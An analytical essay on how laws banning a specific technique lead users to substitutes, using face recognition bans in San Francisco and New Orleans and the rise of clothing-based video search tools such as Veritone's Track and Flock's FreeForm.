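# How bans on a technique lead users to substitutes with the same function

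## How a ban can be worded, and when users switch methods

A technique ban is a legal rule that forbids one method of doing something, such as matching faces against a database or inserting genes into a crop. Lawmakers usually pass such a rule because they object to what the method makes possible. Users who still want the result may find a functional substitute, which is a permitted method that delivers all or part of what the banned one did. This problem arises in fields as different as police surveillance, plant breeding, recreational drugs, computer chips and faked sexual images. Legal scholars treat it mostly as a question of drafting. Criminologists have studied a closely related problem, which they call displacement, for more than thirty years and have counted how often it happens.

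### One aim, three wordings

Suppose a city council wants to stop its police from identifying strangers on the street. Its lawyers could draft the ban in any of these ways:

- Police may not use software that compares images of faces with a database of faces.
- Police may not use any automated system to work out who an unknown person in a public place is.
- Police may not produce a record that attaches a name to a person seen in street footage.

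The sentence about face software uses a technique-based definition, which specifies what the council bans by the method, component or technical property involved. The sentence about working out who someone is uses a function-based definition, which depends on what a system does or enables, whatever the method. The sentence about records uses an output-based definition, which depends on what is produced, here a name tied to a piece of footage.

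Each wording leaves different gaps. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) gives the standard terms for these problems. A definition is over-inclusive when it covers cases that do not need regulating, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive when it leaves out cases that do.

A ban worded in terms of faces misses other ways of identifying strangers. For example, an officer can take a still of a man in a red jacket with a grey rucksack and have software look for the same clothes on other cameras until one shows him unlocking his front door. The ban also covers the face scanner on the police armoury door, which doesn't identify strangers.

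A ban worded by function prevents users from switching to tracking people by their clothing, at least if a court agrees that following a man home amounts to working out who he is. It also stops officers from using software to identify a lost child or an unconscious accident victim. A ban worded by output gives an inspector something definite to look for, namely a record that names someone. But it doesn't cover an officer who reads a name off a screen and writes nothing down, or a system that follows a person for a week without naming them. It does cover a witness statement in which a shopkeeper names a neighbour in the footage.

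All these judgments depend on what the council was trying to achieve. Schuett points to studies showing that face recognition can have gender or race biases. If bias was the council's only concern, a police force that switches to clothing search has done roughly what the council wanted, but if the council wanted to keep people anonymous on the street, the switch defeats the ban. San Francisco and other American cities that have banned police use of face recognition named the method, so whether a switch counts as a failure there depends on which of these concerns one thinks the ban was meant to address.

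### A simple model of switching

Whether a user switches depends on how good the substitute is, how burdensome it is to use, and how much the user wants the result. Let q be the share of the function that a method delivers, V the value of the whole function to the user, and c the burden of using the method, counting money, staff time and delay. The user picks the method with the highest qV − c, and uses none if no method scores above zero.

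Suppose face search has q = 0.9 and c = 10, while clothing search has q = 0.6 and c = 15 because it misses more people and takes an officer longer. A detective on a murder case might put V at 100. Face search is then worth 90 − 10 = 80 and clothing search 60 − 15 = 45. The detective uses face search before the ban and switches to clothing search afterward, because it is still well worth using. The residual function, meaning the share of the original function that users still obtain after the ban, is 0.6 / 0.9, or two thirds.

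For an officer looking for someone who stole a sandwich, V is 20. Face search is worth 18 − 10 = 8, so the officer used it when it was legal. Clothing search is worth 12 − 15 = −3, so the officer stops searching after the ban.

So one ban can deter some users and divert others. With these numbers, clothing search becomes worthwhile at V = 25. Police give up searches worth between about 11 and 25, and switch to clothing for those worth more than 25. The same police station can do both in the same week. The ban will therefore look successful to someone who counts only the lost searches and ineffective to someone who looks only at murder cases.

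The break-even value can also change after the ban. If a vendor improves clothing search so that q rises to 0.8 and c falls to 10, the break-even value drops from 25 to 12.5. The search for the sandwich thief is then worth 16 − 10 = 6, so the officer starts searching again, and the deterrent effect mostly disappears even though the law hasn't changed.

The model reduces the function to one number, q, although a substitute may deliver a different mix of capabilities. For example, clothing search works for an afternoon but fails once people change clothes. The model also doesn't measure harm. A method that finds fewer of the right people may also lead to more of the wrong people being stopped, which increases the harm to passers-by even as q falls.

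### Three responses that are not switching

A police force that is banned from using face search has options besides switching to a new technique. It can ask someone outside the ban, such as a neighbouring force or a private company, to run the same search. It can change the timing, by searching its stored footage before the ban takes effect or by keeping footage to search after the ban lapses. Or it can openly break the rule and risk the penalty.

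These responses to a ban need different remedies. Schuett separates four parts of a regulation's scope: what it covers (material scope), whom it covers (personal scope), where it applies (territorial scope) and when it applies (temporal scope). Switching technique exploits the material scope, handing the search to a neighbour exploits the personal or territorial scope, and searching early exploits the temporal scope. A council that responds to outsourcing by adding clothing search to its list of banned methods changes the material scope, when the gap is in the personal or territorial scope. Open breach exploits no gap in the text, so redrafting does nothing about it.

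In this rough model, face search is worth 80 to the murder detective, and the legal substitute, clothing search, is worth 45. The detective's force should therefore be willing to pay a neighbouring force up to 35 to run the face search, or to risk an expected penalty of up to 35, before it settles for clothing search. In the sandwich thief's case, that limit is 8. A fall in a force's own face searches is consistent with any of these choices, so it alone cannot show that anyone switched technique.

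### Should the law name technologies at all?

If naming a method in a ban leads users to substitutes, the obvious remedy is to word the ban without naming any method, an approach lawyers call technology neutrality. Almada's *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation* describes it as a popular slogan in European digital lawmaking that appears in the European Commission's drafting guidelines, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act.

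In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) examined electronic signatures, the secrecy of communications and the misuse of devices in cybercrime. He concluded that legislators should abstract away from concrete technologies as far as this makes the law durable while still leaving people sufficiently certain about what it requires. A ban on "any automated system to work out who a person is" will outlast several generations of software, but a police lawyer cannot be sure today whether it covers a clothing search. A ban on "software that compares images of faces" is clear now but may be obsolete in five years. For Koops, the right balance between durability and certainty depends on the goal of the rule, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is to interpret the text. He suggests mixing abstract and concrete rules at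 different levels of legislation and reviewing them periodically. For the council, that might mean a function-based ban in the ordinance and a list of covered methods in an annex that officials update each year.

People who praise technology neutrality do not all mean the same thing by it. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, set out to separate these meanings and to ask whether neutrality gets legislators what they want. Neutrality can mean that a law's text mentions no technology, or that the law has the same result across technologies, which may require quite different rules for each. The legal review site Jotwell, discussing other work by Reed, calls the second idea "functional equivalence" and explains that an online rule can differ in form and substance from the offline one if it achieves the same result. A council that cares about anonymity wants the same result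 across technologies, and it might have to name several of them to get it.

Neutral wording also makes a rule harder to follow. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015) compares rules that require a particular component with rules that set a level of performance. A company can easily follow an order to install a component, but under a performance standard it may have to guess which technology will qualify. Small companies find this hardest, so some neutral rules include examples of technologies that qualify. Under a neutrally worded ban, users must guess what to avoid, and a cautious police force may drop lawful tools along with unlawful ones.

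Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* argues that four problems inherent in technology-neutral drafting make it suboptimal and often self-defeating. Its case study is American copyright law, which has rested on technology-neutral default rules for about four decades. Bennett Moses doubts that wording is enough, because drafting techniques may deal properly with the technologies that exist when a law passes but fail as technology changes. On this view, the aim should be a legal system, including courts and agencies, that continues to treat technologies fairly.

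Courts sometimes interpret an old law to cover something its text doesn't mention. Ronald Leenes, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg, describes how the Dutch Supreme Court had to decide whether the law on theft covered electricity. The court found that the law's purpose was to protect an owner's assets, and that electricity was enough like other assets to count. A judge could read "images of faces" just as broadly, but the further a reading departs from the words, the less warning people had that their conduct was banned. American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people must guess at its meaning, and a very broad reading of a clear statute raises a similar concern.

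Paul Ohm argued for specific wording in surveillance law in *The Argument against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010), which Ludvigsen (2025) cites alongside Koops and Reed in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*. Surveillance seems a promising field for this position because the wording also determines who decides about new tools. Police lawyers and judges decide whether a function-based rule covers a new tool, while a rule that names tools requires the legislature to vote again. The effect of naming tools depends on whether the rule is a ban or a permission. If a law bans listed tools, the police may switch to any new tool until legislators act, but if it lets them identify people only with listed tools, they may not substitute a new one until legislators add it.

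### Schuett's test of definitions

Most of this debate compares neutral wording with specific wording in general terms. Schuett is more systematic and lists six requirements for legal definitions, drawn from European Union and American law. The principle of proportionality rules out over-inclusive definitions, and the need for a regulation to be effective rules out under-inclusive ones. Legal certainty and, in the United States, the vagueness doctrine require definitions to be precise and understandable. As a matter of good legislative practice, a definition should also be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical progress.

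Schuett then scores three ways of defining what an AI regulation covers: by technical approach (how someone made the system), by application (what people use it for) and by capability (what it can do). "Yes" means the definition meets the requirement.

| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No |
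| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

Schuett admits that this kind of scoring is subjective, and some entries have better support than others. The marks against technical approaches look well supported. A rule on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results) would cover harmless game-playing programs, while no single technical approach accounts for all the risks a legislator cares about. Capabilities are scored as over-inclusive because an industrial robot and a vending machine can both physically manipulate their surroundings. The "No" for applications on under-inclusiveness has weaker support. Schuett's reason is that systems in the same area of use do not all pose the same risk, which sounds more like a reason to call applications over-inclusive.

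The categories do not correspond exactly to technique, function and output. Schuett classes face recognition as an application because it is a use of machine learning. For a police officer trying to identify someone, face recognition and clothing search are both techniques. Both descriptions are right, because a use of one technology can also be a method of achieving something else. A ban can therefore define an application well and still leave the user's actual purpose unrestricted. The definition of face recognition that Schuett recommends, from a European data protection body, includes both a method and a purpose. It covers the automatic processing of images that contain faces, for purposes that include identification. Clothing search serves the same purpose but falls outside the definition because the software does not need to analyze a face.

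For AI regulation in general, Schuett prefers rules that combine elements. Schuett's example is a rule for face recognition systems that are used in law enforcement and based on supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples. Combining elements makes the rule more precise and less over-inclusive, as Schuett intends, but probably makes it more under-inclusive. A system must meet every element to fall within the rule, so a vendor could avoid this one by training its face matcher without labels. Choosing what to target is even harder for models that can do many different tasks. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, advise regulators to target use cases and impact, and to use technical proxies, such as computing power, sparingly.

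### When the rule itself produces the substitute

The substitutes described so far already existed, but sometimes people develop one because of the ban. The legal scholar Dan Burk called this "perverse innovation" in *Perverse Innovation* (2015), which opens with Europe's strict controls on genetically modified crops. Written Description's *Dan Burk on Perverse Innovation* (2016), a blog summary, describes how breeders used chemicals or radiation to alter plants without triggering those controls. Burk's other examples include Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small car that counted as a light truck under American fuel-economy rules, and two companies that designed their technology around copyright law. Grokster offered file-sharing software that needed no central index of songs, and Aereo streamed broadcast television through a separate tiny antenna for each subscriber.

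In the model, a ban raises the reward for improving q or lowering c on anything it does not cover. Once face search is banned, a better clothing search no longer has to compete with it, so vendors have a reason to spend money on developing one. The amount of switching in the first year may therefore be a poor guide to the amount in the fifth.

Designing a product to fit a gap in a rule does not always work. Grokster and Aereo both lost in the United States Supreme Court, in 2005 and 2014. Burk sees some value in circumvention, since engineers trying to avoid a rule may invent something useful, and lawmakers can try to steer them towards it. This is less comforting to someone who thinks the original rule is sound, because the innovation may be what the rule was meant to prevent, as a better clothing search was for the council.

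### How often does displacement happen?

None of this shows how common switching is. Research on crime is a good reason to be careful about inferring that users will switch because they could. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) tested the long-held assumption that if the police made one crime harder, offenders would commit another, or commit the same one elsewhere. It used evaluations of situational crime prevention, which covers measures that make a particular offence harder or riskier to commit, such as tighter security at cash machines.

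The review started with more than 200 evaluations, of which 102 had looked for side effects. Many had looked for several kinds, so there were 574 inspections in total. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each inspection gave evidence consistent with displacement or with its opposite, a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls among targets that the measure did not cover. The table in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the inspections.

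| What might have changed | Inspections | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement appeared in about a quarter of the inspections, and spillover benefits just as often. In 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved to nearby areas was on average smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

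The "method" row is the most relevant to technique bans. It covers what criminologists call tactical displacement, in which offenders commit the same crime by other means. The rate there is 22%, slightly below the overall figure, but it is based on only 49 inspections. Displacement also outnumbered benefits by 11 to 6 for method, whereas benefits outnumbered displacement by 100 to 62 for place. The reassuring overall result depends heavily on studies of whether crime moved to nearby areas.

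The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions, and offers the percentages as a general guide. Offenders may also have moved to places with no available data or to crimes that victims rarely report, which would make the counts too low.

Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield (2004), one of the better studies of method switching, followed burglaries after a scheme put gates across the alleys behind houses. After a delay, burglars shifted towards front doors and other entry points, but burglary in the area still fell substantially. The model predicts this result when some users are above the break-even line and others are below it.

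Later reviews agree with the 2009 result, but they mostly examine whether crime moves to other places. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, published in 2014, covered 43 studies of interventions in medium-sized and large areas and also found that displacement was not common. *Hot spots policing and crime reduction*, a 2019 review of police work focused on small high-crime locations, found no sign that crime moved to the streets immediately around them, though only about 40% of the studies it covered had reported on displacement.

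The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists three factors that affect whether offenders switch: how motivated they are, how familiar they are with other methods and targets, and whether other opportunities are close at hand. These correspond fairly well to V, c and the supply of substitutes with a decent q. Career criminals and people with an addiction tend to find another way, while casual offenders tend to stop. After street closures and intensive policing at a London prostitution market, many of the women gave up prostitution because they had taken it up only as an easy way to make money. When Sweden tightened identity checks on cheques, fraud fell sharply, and researchers found no rise in the crimes they thought offenders were likely to switch to.

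Like a career criminal and unlike a casual shoplifter, a police department or technology company has a standing need for the function. It also has a budget, and salespeople call to explain what is still legal. I would be surprised if its rate of switching were as low as 22%, though the crime figures are not enough to establish this.

Spillover benefits are possible here as well. Criminologists explain them partly by uncertainty, which leads offenders to overestimate how far a measure reaches. A police force might likewise avoid clothing search if it is unsure whether the method is lawful, particularly under a vaguely worded ban. To find out whether a force avoided clothing search or switched to it, an evaluator would need counts of face and clothing searches from before and after the ban, and the same counts from a similar city that had no ban. Without the second city, the evaluator could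 not tell whether a rise in clothing search was due to the ban or to software improving everywhere.

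## Face recognition bans in American cities

In 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. Companies have since begun selling software that finds people in video by their clothes, hair and build, and the head of one such company has described its product as an answer to limits on tracking faces. The evidence that companies built a substitute is much stronger than the evidence that police in cities with bans have switched to it.

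### What San Francisco banned

The City and County of San Francisco (2019) placed the ban in Chapter 19B of its administrative code. The chapter defines face recognition technology as an automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify someone from their face. City departments may not obtain, keep, access or use this technology on city-issued software or devices, or use information that comes from it.

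Other ways of recognizing a person count as "surveillance technology", a category that covers almost any software or device that collects or processes information that could be linked to an individual or a group. The chapter's examples include number-plate readers, body cameras, and software that recognizes people's voices, irises or ways of walking. A department may use these, but first it has to write an impact report and a use policy, take the policy to a public hearing of the city's Committee on Information Technology, and win a vote of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature.

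Clothing search almost certainly needs approval even though it is not among the ordinance's examples, because the list is open-ended and software that follows a red jacket through street footage processes visual information about the person wearing it. An officer who lost face search in 2019 therefore could not switch to clothing search immediately. In the simple model of switching, the ordinance removed one method and raised c, the burden of use, for the others.

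Voters lowered that burden again in March 2024. Proposition E lets the police acquire and use a new surveillance technology immediately, as long as they submit a policy within a year. They may then keep using it unless the San Francisco Board of Supervisors votes to disapprove. Previously, they needed the Board's approval first. The police used the new process for electronic location trackers, running a pilot under Proposition E. As the pilot was ending, they asked for approval through a 2026 ordinance before the Board.

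Proposition E also removed police cameras and drones from Chapter 19B, provided that the code's chapters on cameras and drones expressly exempt them. The face recognition ban is part of Chapter 19B, so a police lawyer could argue that it no longer applies to footage from those devices. An opponent could respond by citing the ban's opening words, which override the rest of the chapter.

The ban also has gaps in coverage. Biometric Update, a trade news site, reported in 2019 that the rule applied to all 53 city departments but not to businesses or individuals, and that the police could still use footage from private cameras. The ban does not apply to federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt themselves from the entire chapter for investigations and prosecutions if they certify in writing that they need a particular technology.

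### The amendment for devices nobody uses to recognize faces

The original ban was over-inclusive because it applied to obtaining and keeping face recognition technology as well as using it. Many ordinary phones and laptops can unlock by scanning their owner's face, so a department that bought one would own the technology even if nobody turned the feature on.

The Board corrected this in December 2019 by a vote of 11 to 0. The amendment, Ordinance 286-19 in the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019), names no product, but its conditions fit a phone well. A department may keep a device with face recognition if all of these hold:

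- The manufacturer installed the feature as standard, and the department needs the device's other functions for essential city work.
- The department did not acquire the device in order to recognize faces.
- Nobody can delete the feature.
- The department does not use it.

Before buying a new device of this kind, officials must also record that the product is unavailable without the feature. Departments that own such devices must certify each year that they comply and post the certificate online.

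The amendment solved the larger problem, ownership, but city workers still may not unlock a city phone with their own faces. Unlocking a phone this way identifies no stranger, but the definition covers verifying a person as well as identifying one. A ban on the function of identifying strangers would have needed no amendment or certificates.

The Board took about seven months to fix the parts of the text that covered too much, but it has done less about the methods the ban leaves out. The amendments to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2024) left voice, iris and gait recognition on the approval list, and as of January 2025 face recognition was still the only method the chapter banned outright. One likely reason is that an overly broad ban annoys the city's own departments, which can ask for a change, whereas a missing method mostly affects passers-by who don't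 know that anyone is using it.

### New Orleans named clothing as well

A city could try to prevent switching by extending its ban to other biometric traits, such as gait, voice and iris. The ban would still not cover a system that searches for people by their clothing, such as a red jacket. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told MIT Technology Review that laws often refer to "biometric data" without clearly defining it. The phrase usually means traits that stay fixed, such as a face, gait or fingerprint, although body size is a borderline case.

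New Orleans went further in December 2020, when its council banned four technologies outright: face recognition, "characteristic recognition and tracking software", predictive policing, and devices that imitate phone masts to locate phones (The Lens, *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance tech*). The vote was 6 to 1 (Biometric Update, *Facial recognition legislation rolls on in New Orleans and Oakland*), and the ban also covered data that others had obtained with face recognition.

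A later draft policy, the New Orleans Police Department's *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, defines "characteristic tracking" broadly. The definition lists size, age, weight, speed, path, clothing and accessories, along with any other trait useful for tracking, and names one commercial product, BriefCam, as an example. This is close to a function-based definition, since almost any way of following a person through video would meet it. The definition also includes objects and the make and model of vehicles, so it would cover software that looks for a stolen red pickup truck.

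The face recognition part of the New Orleans ban lasted about a year and a half, until the council reversed it in July 2022. The new ordinance let police request face searches when investigating a wide range of crimes. The mayor welcomed the change in a statement (City of New Orleans, 2022), but the ACLU of Louisiana complained that officials had admitted they had no evidence that face recognition would reduce violence.

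### How attribute search works

In a face recognition search, an officer starts with a picture of an unknown person. The software finds the face and converts it into a list of numbers, called a template. It compares the template with those from pictures of known people, such as arrest photographs, and returns a ranked list of candidates, each with a name or record number. An examiner should then check whether any candidate is the person in the officer's picture.

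Attribute search needs no file of known people. A typical system works in these steps:

1. A detection model goes through the video frame by frame and draws a box around each figure that it classes as a person.
2. A second model encodes what is inside the box. It may assign labels such as "long dark hair" or "backpack", each with a probability, or it may convert the whole figure into a list of numbers, so that people who look alike get similar lists.
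3. An officer picks labels from a menu, types a description or selects a figure from the footage, and the software ranks the recorded figures by how well they fit.
4. The software compares figures from different cameras and links those that look alike, often ruling out impossible journeys, such as two miles in one minute. This gives a timeline of probable sightings.

Plain-language search depends on a model trained on captioned pictures. The model learns to give a phrase and a matching picture similar lists of numbers, so an officer can search for descriptions that aren't on a preset menu.

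Searching video for a combination of traits can narrow a crowd to a few people. Suppose 10,000 people pass a city's cameras in an afternoon. One in 20 wears a red jacket, one in 10 carries a grey rucksack and one in five has long dark hair. If these traits are independent of each other, 10,000 × 1/20 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 10 people have all three, and an officer can look through ten clips in a few minutes. On the day of a football match, when half the crowd is wearing red jackets, the same search returns 100 people.

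Each extra trait also adds another chance to miss the right person, because the software may misread it. A coat that looks red in daylight, for example, may look brown under a street lamp. If the software identifies each trait correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, the right person will pass all three filters about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

| | Face recognition | Attribute search |
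|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A picture of a face | A description, or a still of a person |
| Compares it with | Pictures of known people | Other figures in the footage |
| Result | Possible names | Possible sightings |
| Needs a visible face | Yes | No |
| Works after a change of clothes | Yes | Poorly |

Attribute search doesn't identify anyone by name, but officers can use it to trace a person to a place where a name is available, such as a home, a parked car with a license plate or a shop where the person paid by card. For a detective with an afternoon of footage from a murder scene, that may be nearly as good as a face match. It is of little use for checking whether a man in a photograph was at a protest last spring, unless he wore the same clothes both times.

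### Veritone's Track

The best-known product of this kind is Track, made by the video analytics company Veritone. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* brought it to wide attention in May 2025. Track then had 400 customers, including state and local police departments and universities. Users could search by body size, gender, hair, shoes, clothing and accessories, and could add footage from body cameras, drones, public YouTube videos and clips uploaded by residents. The software could assemble a timeline of one person's movements across locations and video feeds. It worked only on recorded video at the time, but Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, expected it to run on live feeds within a year.

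Steelberg said the idea for Track began with the question of how to help find criminals "if we're not allowed to track people's faces". That is a direct statement of what Burk called perverse innovation. But Steelberg also gave a second reason, that Track works when a face is hidden or out of view, which would make it useful even without any bans.

The ACLU learned of Track from the magazine. Wessler gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. He argued that following that person across many saved videos is "pretty equivalent to face recognition". He also thought Track lets police search footage they would once have ignored because it showed no clear face. The ACLU analyst Jay Stanley said it was the first product he had seen that made broad tracking of particular people feasible at scale.

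Jon Gacek, who ran Veritone's public-sector business, replied that Track was a "culling tool" for finding the important parts of videos, not a general surveillance tool. This is a fair description of how a detective might use it to cut 200 hours of footage down to 20 minutes, but it fits the timelines less well. Software that assembles one person's movements across several cameras does more than sort footage, whatever the officer intends to do with the result.

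Wessler's comparison also has limits, since it holds for someone with one winter coat but much less for someone who changes jackets every day. Track may not avoid the problem of racial bias either, which was one reason for the bans. A spokesperson said the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart, although users cannot search by it. It is unclear whether Track makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

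### Flock's FreeForm

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, is best known for its number-plate cameras, which thousands of law enforcement agencies across 49 states use. It also sells video cameras and a tool called FreeForm for searching their footage. Flock Safety's *Flock FreeForm* advertises the tool as a way to cut review time "without facial recognition". An officer can type "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat" and get matching clips. The search can include cameras belonging to other agencies, businesses and neighbouring properties if their owners have agreed to share footage. Officers can also set an alert for when a suspect appears.

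In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reported on data showing that police officers had typed searches for people, rather than cars, at least hundreds of times. Some descriptions were vague, such as "person on skateboard", and some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. A few searches mentioned race or signs of a person's politics. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* listed more examples from the same data, including one that began "white woman wearing grey shirt" and went on to describe her hair, shorts and shoes.

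"At least hundreds" is a small number for a company with thousands of police customers, but it is a minimum, and it shows that officers use the tool to look for people.

Flock's public statements have been inconsistent. On its web page *Safety Is a Fundamental Right*, Flock Safety says it cannot recognize, identify or track individuals. But its chief executive, Garrett Langley, acknowledged in a letter to a US Senate committee in September 2026 that users could search for humans in its images, as Crimmins (2026) reported in *How do you solve a problem like Flock?*. The company then said that this applies only to cameras that do not read number plates, and that searches rely on visible features such as shirt colour and glasses, "not a biometric template". It also said it blocks searches related to race, skin tone or ethnicity. The search for a white woman in a grey shirt is hard to reconcile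 with such a block, unless Flock introduced it later or the filter misses some wordings.

The point about templates describes the technique accurately, and it would matter a great deal to a lawyer reading a ban on face recognition. But officers can find the person in the grey shirt on several cameras either way, so it matters less to that person.

Flock announced new safeguards in August 2026, after reports that officers had used its cameras to follow partners and relatives. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) describes the main ones. The default storage period for plate data falls from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep their current period. By the end of the year, every non-emergency police search will need a case code, and all police customers will have to use a tool that flags abnormal searching. Cities can also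 choose the offences for which other agencies may search their cameras.

Most of this concerns license plates. Langley did not mention searches for people, though a case code required for "all" police searches should cover FreeForm too. The ACLU (2026) doubted that codes would achieve much, because officers had typed "hehehe" when an earlier rule required them to state a reason. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, said in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) that the underlying problem was police deciding for themselves whom to search for, without a judge's warrant.

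A week later, Constantin (2026), in *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement*, summarized a WIRED investigation into OS Investigate, a Flock product that lets police look for people by their driving patterns, without starting from a plate number, name or crime. A ban that listed only faces, gaits and clothes would not cover this product, but the New Orleans definition might, because it mentions speed and path.

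### Did the bans cause any of this?

Steelberg's account is good evidence that Veritone developed Track partly because of limits on face recognition, but not that police in San Francisco or Oakland bought it because they could no longer search by face. MIT Technology Review reported that Veritone had public-sector clients in California and other states, but could not establish whether anyone was using Track in a place that banned face recognition.

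Many of Track's users had no ban to avoid. Federal prosecutors, who began using it in August 2024, aren't bound by city ordinances. Veritone also sells face recognition to the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. An agency allowed to use both tools would presumably use attribute search when a camera has missed the face, as an addition to face recognition rather than a substitute. Many of Flock's users also have no ban to avoid, since its network covers nearly the whole country and only a few places have bans. Flock may use the words "without facial recognition" in its advertising more to reassure residents who dislike the technology than to satisfy any law.

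San Francisco has both a face recognition ban and Flock license plate cameras. In *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'*, Sturm (2026) reported in October on new city rules to prevent misuse of the plate data. Flock says these cameras do not support searches for people, so their presence alone does not show that San Francisco's police search for anyone by clothing.

Comparing San Francisco with a similar city that had no ban would be a poor test of this. The ban came five years before federal prosecutors started using Track, so the city's police may never have been able to choose freely between searching faces and searching clothes at scale. A city whose police give up face recognition now, when attribute search is already on the market, would be a better test. Flock advertises search histories and audit logs, so the records for such a study probably exist.

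The evidence is clearer that cities switch from one vendor to another. Rankin and Lauer cite a count by the protest group DeFlock that more than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or turned off their cameras between January and mid-August 2026. Crimmins notes that many cities are moving to rivals such as Axon, whose technology does the same or similar things. The cause is easier to see here because the cities dropped one supplier and hired another for the same job. Benn Jordan, a data scientist who had hacked a Flock camera, told the Senate hearing that the problem "doesn't go away by removing one company".

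### Getting someone else to search faces

Police barred from running a face search can also ask an outsider to run it, which gives them the banned method with the same accuracy. At least in New Orleans, the evidence for this is more concrete than any evidence about Track.

After the 2022 reversal, the city's police could lawfully send requests to LA-SAFE, a state centre where agencies share intelligence. Biometric Update reports that a 2023 federal audit found 19 requests, all through LA-SAFE, and one confirmed match. Slow processing and a low match rate had discouraged officers from using the service.

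Project NOLA, a private non-profit that runs cameras in the city, offered a faster service. It scanned the faces of passers-by, compared them with a list of suspects and sent possible matches to officers through an app. According to the campaign group MediaJustice's *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2025), this went on for two years, although city policy since 2022 had forbidden face recognition for ongoing surveillance. The privacy group EPIC says that the police clearly violated the ordinance, and that Project NOLA can also track clothing, cars and bikes.

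The difference between the two services fits the simple model. LA-SAFE was slow and seldom found anyone, so it had a high c and a low q, and officers rarely used it. The app required almost no effort. No count of the app's alerts comparable to the 19 requests is available, so it is unclear how much more officers relied on it. The restriction may not have driven them to the app, since a force with no restriction might also have welcomed free alerts. Still, a named police force did receive a restricted function from an outsider while the restriction was in force, and nobody has shown that for Track.

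San Francisco's drafters seem to have anticipated that departments would ask neighbouring forces to run face searches for them. A department that receives face recognition results by accident does not break the rule, provided it did not request or solicit them and it records the event in its annual report. This implies that asking a neighbouring force for a search is a breach. The main clause is less clear, because it bans information from face recognition on software or devices that the city issued. A lawyer defending the city could argue that a search on a neighbour's computer is not covered. But the exception for accidental receipt would then have hardly any purpose, so the stricter reading is probably right.

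After the Project NOLA arrangement came to light, two New Orleans council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, drafted an ordinance to authorize real-time face recognition and characteristic tracking. They probably would not have included characteristic tracking if they had thought the police were already free to use it, which suggests that the 2020 restriction still had some force. Thomas withdrew the proposal in September 2025, as Axios reported in *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

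### The bans in late 2026

San Francisco has kept its ban while weakening the oversight around it. Since the end of 2024, departments have had to report on their surveillance technology every two years after the first report, instead of every year. In October 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey wanted to limit enforcement of Chapter 19B, which lets private parties sue over violations, according to 48 Hills (2025), a local news site that opposed the idea. Mission Local (2026) reported that the Board voted 7 to 4 in July 2026 for a 362-page revision of the city's codes, despite objections to its changes to surveillance reporting. Before the vote, Bultman (2026) had warned in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that one provision would reduce oversight.

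48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) argues that all this has made the ban ineffective. That goes too far if the ban was meant only to keep the police from using face recognition, since most of the changes concern other technologies and the paperwork for them. The argument is more persuasive if the ban was meant to let people walk through the city unobserved, because the approval process was the only part of the chapter that restricted police use of substitutes, and Proposition E lets the police complete it afterwards.

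Laws elsewhere vary considerably. In 2025 MIT Technology Review described Oakland's ban as nearly complete, like San Francisco's, while Maine and Montana sharply limited police use of face recognition and did not allow it on live video. New Orleans still permits partial use, as it has since 2022.

Milwaukee's police no longer use face recognition, according to Blake (2026), in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers in Milwaukee's criminal justice system*. The department imposed the ban itself, without a city ordinance, so it may be easier to undo. Cases that involved earlier face searches are still going through the courts, and some defence lawyers are asking how accurate those searches were and whether prosecutors disclosed them.

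## Biometric rules in the European Union and Britain

New Orleans tried to prevent switching between techniques by adding clothing, speed and path to its ban. The European Union instead defined one of its bans largely by a system's function, identifying people at a distance. Police there cannot avoid this ban by switching from faces to voices or gait, although the definition still leaves out clothing. Britain plans to regulate police use of face recognition rather than ban it, and has considered covering searches for a suspect's jacket under the same law.

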